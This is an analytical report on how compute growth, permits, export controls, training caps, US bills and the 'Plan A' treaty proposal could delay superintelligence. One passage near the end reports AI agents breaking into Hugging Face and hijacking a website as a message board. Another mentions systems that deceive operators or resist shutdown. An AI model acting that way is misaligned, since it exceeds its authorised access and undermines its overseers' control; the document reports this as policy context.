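Growth in computing power could slow even without shortages, because bigger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment.

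| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

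Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. These waits add up from one round to the next because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in one go. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion of compute in 2025, and its stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the lengthening waits to push this back to about 2035.

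The five-year delay is a best guess. Epoch AI concedes that the extra wait per tenfold increase could be as short as four months. Developers can also shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money, and investors would not need to wait for a product launch if tests of a new model reliably predicted its earnings.

There is little sign of the slowdown so far. Sales of AI computing power grew sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing since then, and any recent dip may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training compute for frontier language models is still growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

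But training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share of that capacity used by one frontier training run will double every year, from 2.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2030. Longer runs would delay the limit a little, and competition between several companies would bring it forward. So unless chip production speeds up, the growth of training compute has to slow from fivefold to about 2.5-fold a year before the end of the decade.

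Money could run out sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and of a next-generation run at $1–10 billion. If the models do not earn enough, companies may cut their spending sharply, and further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

### A worked example

The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use make it possible to turn a slowdown into years. Yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms make effective compute grow 11.25-fold. A thousandfold increase therefore takes

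ln 1,000 ÷ ln 11.25 = 6.91 ÷ 2.42 ≈ 2.9 years.

If companies keep spending the same amount each year, only better hardware raises their physical compute, by 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, and the thousandfold gain takes 6.91 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 4.6 years.

But algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute, since researchers need it for experiments. Physical compute was growing 3.75-fold a year and now grows 1.5-fold, so the logarithm of its annual growth factor has fallen from 1.32 to 0.41, or 31% of its old value. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, its logarithm falls from 1.10 to 0.34, a gain of 1.4-fold a year. The thousandfold increase then takes 6.91 ÷ (0.41 + 0.34) ≈ 9.3 years, using unrounded figures.

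| Investment | Algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow a thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps growing | Improve 3× a year | 11.25× a year | 2.9 years |
| Stops growing | Still improve 3× a year | 4.5× a year | 4.6 years |
| Stops growing | Slow in proportion to compute, to 1.4× a year | 2.1× a year | 9.3 years |
| Stops growing | AI doubles their pace, to 9× a year | 13.5× a year | 2.7 years |

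This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how much more effective compute superintelligence needs. In it, the same slowdown in compute delays superintelligence by 1.7 or 6.4 years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. In the last row, AI's help fully offsets the lost investment, although progress would have been faster still if investment had kept growing.

A freeze on electricity would have a similar effect to a freeze on investment. Chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, so physical compute would grow at that rate on a fixed power supply. The figures in the second and third rows would become 4.8 and 11.2 years.

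The assumed fall in compute growth is large but not outlandish. It is close to that in *Slowdown After 2028*, where training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, it would take another 20 to 25 years to repeat the increase seen in the roughly six years since ChatGPT's breakthrough.

### If algorithms depend only on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most detailed case for the third row of the table. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they ask what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They begin by assuming that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. They then assume that algorithms improve according to

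dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A faster rate could not last, because ideas would get harder more quickly than the supply of experiments increased.

The last step is to assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a laboratory's research compute. Then

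growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the rate METR had observed.

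To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and one slope fitted both families well. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because their developers had not increased the training data along with model size. The researchers don't consider a test on two families decisive.

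They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed growth continues after that at the 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

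Adding human researchers to the model as an input barely changes these delays, because halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if γ declines as models get larger, as the levelling-off may indicate, even a near milestone, one-week tasks at 50% reliability, is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The model's most important assumption is that only experiment compute improves algorithms. A million AI researchers would add nothing in this model, however good their judgement. The model therefore rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, so its results are not evidence against one. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model applies only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

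Progress since then casts doubt on the model. At the latest rate, the two doublings needed to go from the week-long tasks of November 2026 to month-long ones would be complete in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The figures Naam cites imply an 80% horizon of six to nine hours on test tasks, so one-month tasks at that reliability would follow in spring 2028. These dates rest on uncertain measurements. But the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in compute, also shouldn't happen if progress is proportional to compute growth. The proportional rule could still describe the future if the acceleration came from one-off gains, such as the move to reinforcement learning, but it is a poor guide if AI's own contribution to progress keeps growing.

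### Ten times less compute

A company might also lose compute it already has. Suppose its compute falls to a tenth of the previous level after AI has automated most of the research, and it cuts the compute for training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. Effective compute is usually calculated by multiplying all the compute ever used in training by today's algorithmic efficiency. Dividing that total by ten would imply that the company's best model suddenly gets worse, although the company still has it. If the total is left alone, the formula treats each new algorithm as improving training done years earlier. A more realistic formula would count a better algorithm only towards computing done after its discovery.

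On that basis, progress at first slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, because improving algorithms make the reduced training budget go further. The eventual slowdown, N, can be found by comparing the company with a twin whose compute stays constant, at the moment each reaches the same capability. The company with less compute needs algorithms 10/N times as efficient as its twin's to get there. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, and its next improvement is harder. If the cut alone reduces research output by a factor r, and each 1% gain in efficiency makes the next one d% harder, then

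N = r × (10/N)^d.

With r = 2.5 and d = 1, N is 5. The company takes five times as long as its twin to reach each level of capability, though its algorithms are twice as good at that level. N would be only 2.5 if ideas did not get harder to find, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely fast.

The formula does not include how fast AI improves at research, because it compares the two companies when their AIs are equally capable. A rapid intelligence explosion and a gradual one would therefore slow by similar factors. Simulations in 2026 with a modified version of the AI Futures Model gave a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. At the median, a takeoff that would last one year with constant compute would last about six years with a tenth as much. The true factor could be somewhat higher, because the simulations treat training as one continuous run,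 while a real laboratory sometimes has to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with less compute.

### Where the models disagree

Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both attribute most research progress to compute. The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research output about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as many human coders working in parallel raise it only about twofold. In the model, even unlimited coding labour cannot raise output more than 15-fold. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, it projected slower growth in compute and staff than before, which made its forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later. Counting experiment compute as an input to research made the date another year later.

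The disagreement comes from research judgement. In the AI Futures Model, research judgement improves as AI does, so research can speed up on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and colleagues do not include this improvement, so their analysis stays in the third row of the worked example permanently, while the AI Futures Model can move from near the third row to the fourth as AI takes over the research. The TasteVal results support the AI Futures Model on this point, though only for small, well-defined problems.

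### Why the date of the limit matters

The two approaches therefore disagree less about the effect of a limit that arrives early. If training and experiment compute both stop growing completely, the AI Futures Model gives the following dates with one set of Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters.

| Growth in compute | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues as projected | 2030 | 2031, about 16 months later |
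| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | 2044 or later, more than five years later |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2035, about four years later |

Stopping the growth of computing power in 2027 would delay superintelligence by some 13 years, while stopping it in 2029 would delay it by about four. One reason for the difference is that existing chips would keep running after growth stops. At the present growth rate of about threefold a year, a laboratory would have nine times as much experiment compute in 2029 as in 2027. By 2029, AI would also be much closer to automating the laboratory's coding. The earlier halt would therefore slow the long period in which people still do much of the work, while the later one would mainly slow the takeoff. Tripling the length of a 16-month takeoff would add less than three years.

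*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a deliberately simple model with invented numbers, in which the delay depends on how much compute exists when software is first good enough for AGI. It assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, that physical compute grows about 28% a year, and that software alone would take about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. If the world has eight times the compute AGI needs when the software is ready, hardware never becomes the limit. If it has twice what AGI needs, AGI arrives on time, but compute must then grow another 50-fold, which takes 15.6 years and makes superintelligence almost four years late. If it has only three-quarters of what AGI needs, AGI is about a year late and superintelligence nearly eight years late.

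These delays come largely from the slow growth Burtsev assumes. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales do now, the worst of the three cases would delay AGI by about four months and would not delay superintelligence. However, the example treats hardware only as a limit on which AIs can run. Burtsev notes that compute can also speed up research, in which case a shortage would cause longer delays.

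A late limit could also be more serious than the AI Futures Model suggests if better algorithms pay off only in bigger training runs. The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to a million leaves capability at 10,000 until T grows too. An automated laboratory could then discover brilliant methods but be unable to use them. The real limit is probably much less strict, but there is evidence for one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms may therefore have depended on growing compute.

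In the worked example, once investment stops growing, progress that would have taken a year on the old trend takes 1.6 years if algorithms are unaffected and 3.3 years if they slow in proportion. If investment stops growing at the start of 2029, a forecaster who otherwise expected superintelligence at the start of 2030 would add between seven months and 2.3 years. One who expected it at the start of 2035 would add between 3.7 and 13.6 years, which could move it from the 2030s to the late 2040s. A compute shortage at the end of this decade would therefore delay superintelligence most if it was already some way off.

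## How regulation could delay or cap AI development

Governments can slow AI development on purpose, or as a side effect of rules about electricity bills and pollution. How much a rule delays superintelligence depends mainly on which stage of developing or selling AI it restricts, because developers can use a model to help build its successor without putting it on sale.

| What the rule restricts | Example | Would it slow work on a model that stays inside the company? |
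| --- | --- | --- |
| Building data centres | New York's one-year pause on permits | Yes, unless the company can build elsewhere |
| Selling chips | US export controls | Only in countries that cannot buy the chips |
| Training | A cap in FLOP, or a licence to train | Yes |
| Release | Government testing before a launch | Not directly |
| Several of these at once, across borders | A treaty between the United States and China | Yes |

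### Limits on data centres

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause the building of large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order bars the state for a year from issuing environmental permits to new sites that can use 50 MW or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Companies had by then asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to the state's grid. In Texas, a far larger market, the environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections.

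After the November midterm elections, Thomas (2026) counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause on data centers (*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*). Developers plan to build 158.6 GW in these nine states, about two-fifths of everything planned nationwide.

Far less than 158.6 GW of capacity is likely to be delayed. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that US developers will add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030. If the new Texas pause lasts until September 2027, it would delay about 3 GW. If the pauses last another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, leaving the country with about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. At roughly 30 GW of additions a year, that 7 GW shortfall is about three months of construction, and Rystad expects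 most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

The effect is small because the pauses mostly affect projects that still need approval, which make up only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects developers to complete. About half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is already under construction or has a roof on. Slow construction delays nearly a third of the capacity expected in those two years, far more than the pauses do. The estimate assumes that agencies take two months to issue approvals once a pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the 3 GW would become about 7 GW.

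Counts of local pauses on data centers vary widely. A Bipartisan Policy Center report in July found 54, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities found that at least 76 local governments had tried to adopt a pause or ban, and most had succeeded, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), which uses software to follow the meetings of more than 9,000 cities and counties, had counted 632 places by 10 September. In November, voters in 38 places voted on at least 41 more measures and approved nearly every moratorium among them, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

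These counts don't measure how much computing is at stake, since a town can ban data centres that nobody wanted to build there. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoria project by project. The affected areas had about 21 GW of planned capacity, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late, according to Tom’s Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in 2027. Its audit left out the Texas permit pause.

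The highest estimate of blocked capacity is also 38 GW, by coincidence. The blog Live in the Future takes it from Bernstein Research and compares it with a total operating US capacity of 15 GW. The 15 GW figure is hard to reconcile with Rystad's forecast, which implies that the US already has at least 56 GW. Bernstein also seems to count every project that opposition has stalled, including those that might never have gone ahead.

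Longer-lasting rules impose financial requirements. From January, Virginia will require large new electricity customers to commit to 14 years of grid capacity and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 1 GW site, that is up to $1.5 billion, or about 6% of the hardware cost at the price xAI paid for its first Colossus site. The leading AI companies can probably meet these terms without difficulty, but speculators will struggle to. If the rule removes speculative projects from the queue for grid connections, it could even help the companies training frontier models.

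A pause on permits could hurt those companies more where they rely on their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. About half of the planned capacity in Texas would generate its own power, and the state's pause covered the air permits that gas plants need.

Some rules would speed up construction. On 9 November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and protect other customers from the grid costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Faster federal permits would mostly help power projects that take years to complete, so they would add little supply before 2030. They also would not lift a pause on state permits.

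### Export controls on chips

US export controls slow Chinese developers and leave more chips for everyone else. If an American company is going to build the first superintelligence, the controls do little to delay it and mainly affect how far ahead of China that company would be.

US controls on chip exports to China have been unstable. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If each of those chips performed like an H100, they would together have about four-fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2, or 11 times that of Huawei's data centre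 at Horinger. For a country short of good chips, one licensing decision can therefore affect computing power more than years of domestic construction.

Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November, and a week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties want to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

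Enforcing these rules requires knowing where chips are. Nvidia now makes some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are located, and a treaty limiting AI training would need similar checks on a much larger scale.

### Caps and licences on training

The most direct way to hold AI below a chosen level is to limit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP. Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. This is possible because frontier AI needs so much hardware, which is also why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as one of the most promising things to inspect.

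A fixed cap on training compute weakens every year as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year to hold capability constant. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within five years. Eventually, runs that exceed the cap would be small enough to hide. The proposed treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. Such research would be harder for inspectors to detect than chips, since a few researchers can work out ideas on a whiteboard.

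A training licence is less drastic, since a company may proceed once a regulator approves. It delays each model that needs one by the length of the review plus the time the company takes to meet the conditions.

So far the United States has relied on companies to restrain themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord focuses on measures such as safety audits. A White House body has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Hiring auditors does not itself slow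 training, though an audit may uncover a reason to stop.

### Approval before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

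Customers lost access to Anthropic's models for 19 days. A company's own researchers may still be able to use a model after it is withdrawn from sale, just as Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview before the company announced it.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every three months and the government takes a month to review each one. If the rule covers only public release, the laboratory's researchers can use the model during the review, so the public gets each model a month later but research isn't delayed. If the rule also covers internal use, the researchers have to wait, so each generation takes four months and six generations take 24 months instead of 18.

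A long ban on releasing models would reduce an AI company's revenue and might leave it unable to pay for its next data centre. In the short run, though, the company could use the chips that would have served customers for experiments, so a ban might speed up research before slowing it down. Outsiders would also know less about what the best models could do.

The largest recent change to AI rules outside the United States loosened them. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern sensitive uses of AI, so the postponement matters more for adoption than for frontier research. China is moving towards stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country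 would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training, but the announcement is too general to use for estimating a delay.

### The proposals before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Other bills would order shutdowns or ban superintelligence, but none of these measures is law.

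| Proposal | Main powers | Could it slow development itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released | Mostly indirectly, through lost sales |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, revised by Trahan) | Audits and incident reports; the June version also has emergency orders | Yes, in an emergency: the orders can suspend development and internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Yes: the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
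| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A working shutdown mechanism in the most advanced systems | Yes, if officials order a slowdown or shutdown to prevent a catastrophe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence | Yes: advanced development pauses until a new federal agency sets safeguards |

This section's description of the Kill Switch Act's powers is based on *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026). Kyler doubts that such safeguards would work against systems that can deceive the people who run them.

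The Sanders and Casar bill would go furthest, partly because of how it defines superintelligence. Its criteria include whether a system can accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. METR has already found AI accelerating research at Anthropic, so if any one criterion were enough, the ban would apply to systems far less capable than what AI researchers usually call superintelligence. If a system had to meet all the criteria, a superintelligence that obeyed its operators might be legal.

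Congress may not pass any of these soon. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat was in favour, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would still have to join them. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

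States have more room to act because none of the three major proposals would override stronger state laws. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### Plan A: holding superintelligence back to 2040

The most detailed proposal for deliberate delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and hold back superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed that year. The group recommends the plan and predicts what would happen if governments carried it out, but does not expect them to do so.

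Under the agreement, AI reaches roughly the level of top human experts in the first half of the 2030s and stays there while researchers work on making stronger systems safe. Companies publish everything about their research except the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Other governments can then check the work, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of people in the United States do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the plan.

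In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the two governments could verify a deal without having to trust each other. First, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They then find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and they can trace many of the others through sales records. Finally, the owners move the chips to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors check that monitoring equipment is installed and has not been tampered with. That equipment would take one to two years to develop, so a deal signed in a crisis might start without it.

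In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to check compliance with some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government might use the other 1.5% for a secret project, but the group calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The previous section's formula for a company that loses nine-tenths of its compute gives a similar answer. With one-thirtieth of the compute and the same central assumptions, a one-year takeoff would last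 about 11 years. But a secret project under Plan A could also read everyone else's published research, which would shorten the time it needed.

Hidden chips are one reason the plan ends in 2040 instead of aiming for an indefinite halt. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors can't be sure of finding every computer capable of it. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

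Reaching a deal may be harder than verifying compliance. The AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly agree, since it shares many American worries and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. An essay published in November by Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, gives this some support by warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that whatever attracts China would repel Washington. Plan A offers Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, but a version that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The objection seems right about today's politics, and the AI Futures Project does not really dispute it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that it is still good to recommend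 the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

Another worry is that the deal could fail halfway. Plan A lets companies keep adding chips while it restrains research on algorithms. If the supply of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, after five years the world would have almost 100 times as much as when the deal began. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this compute to dry tinder, because anyone who broke the deal could turn it all to AI research at once. How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the plan. A far faster intelligence explosion could hardly make things worse if one was coming anyway and would almost certainly have ended in human extinction. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the plan could cause the one it was meant to avoid.

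Plan A proposes an arrangement in which cheating would destroy the cheater's own hardware. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would accept similar exposure. This might deter a calculating government, but the United States would have to place its most valuable industrial assets next to its main rival, and the Senate seems unlikely to agree to that.

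An alternative is to limit chips and leave most research alone. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes that this version would be easier to enforce and would avoid the tinder problem. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one person who worked on the project guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves cause a delay of 15 to 30 years. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that published research would probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Who is right depends on whether developing better algorithms requires large experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

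### Does competition defeat regulation?

Opponents of local moratoria on data centres already use the usual argument against slowing down, which is that others will continue. In La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an industry coalition, calls data centres the country's next foundational infrastructure and warns that halting them would erode national interests. The argument is at least partly right within the United States, because developers can move to other states. States with no new regulator or statewide pause hold about half of the capacity that Rystad expects but developers have not yet started.

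If one country restricts AI development alone, the resulting delay depends on how far behind its nearest competitor is and how fast that competitor can move. Suppose the United States halted frontier training while Chinese developers were a year behind. They would catch up in a year at the American pace, but would take longer with a fraction of the chips. Export controls on chips therefore increase the delay that a unilateral American halt could achieve. The halt would also give China the lead, so American politicians are unlikely to choose it.

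Competition might also produce restraint without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems about to give one country control through superintelligence. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states much as the threat of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers. Data centres are fragile enough to make the threat believable. But a rival may not recognise a dangerous project in time if the decisive progress comes from software, on chips that look the same from outside as they did a year earlier.

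Accidents have already changed policy faster than arguments did. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took over a German website to use as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported this in early September, and by the end of that month the president had gone from talking of a hoax to signing an accord. The accord is weak, but a worse accident could lead to stronger measures just as quickly.

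US public opinion favours slower AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports that 64% of US adults held that view in an October 2026 poll. In one exit poll a month later, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 78% of the winning congressional candidates it examined backed regulation or restrictions on data centres, but only 16% backed a ban or moratorium at any level of government.

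Much of the public pressure for restrictions is about electricity prices and local construction. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) cites polls in which 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own communities. Politicians can satisfy those voters by making developers pay for the grid, and most of the winning candidates for governor campaigned on doing so. The most popular restrictions are therefore among the least likely to delay superintelligence by more than a few months.

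Stronger rules would also take time to come into effect. Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in the spring of 2027, they would start in the autumn of 2028. If it had to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, they would start in the second half of 2030 at the earliest. By then, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a world without a deal would already have superintelligence or be months away from it.

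## Why the use of AI may lag its capabilities by years

Even if no shortage or law stops developers from building superintelligence, hospitals, courts and factories might take many years to make much use of it. The best-known case for such a delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy as those did, over decades and under human control.

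### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. The examples in the table are from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Ideas and computing power |
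| Innovation | Companies build products on it | An AI code editor | Learning from costly mistakes |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits and skills |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit it | Extreme personalisation | Agreement among many people |

Suppose that for some use of AI the four stages take one, two, five and twelve years, so the effects arrive after 20 years. If AI researchers become so fast that the first stage, invention, takes no time, the effects still take 19 years. In practice the stages overlap, because developers learn from users what to fix, but this ties product development to the pace of real use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

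High test scores are weak evidence about the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge and is a poor measure of the ability to practise law. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

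Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to be gradual because automating a task makes it cheap, and people then turn to work that machines can't do. That is a fair description of past automation, but it assumes that such work remains. A superintelligence might leave very little of it, so the argument applies much better to the AI of the next few years than to what might follow.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. The 2025 essay had described a gradual increase in automation as more likely. They still hold that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects.

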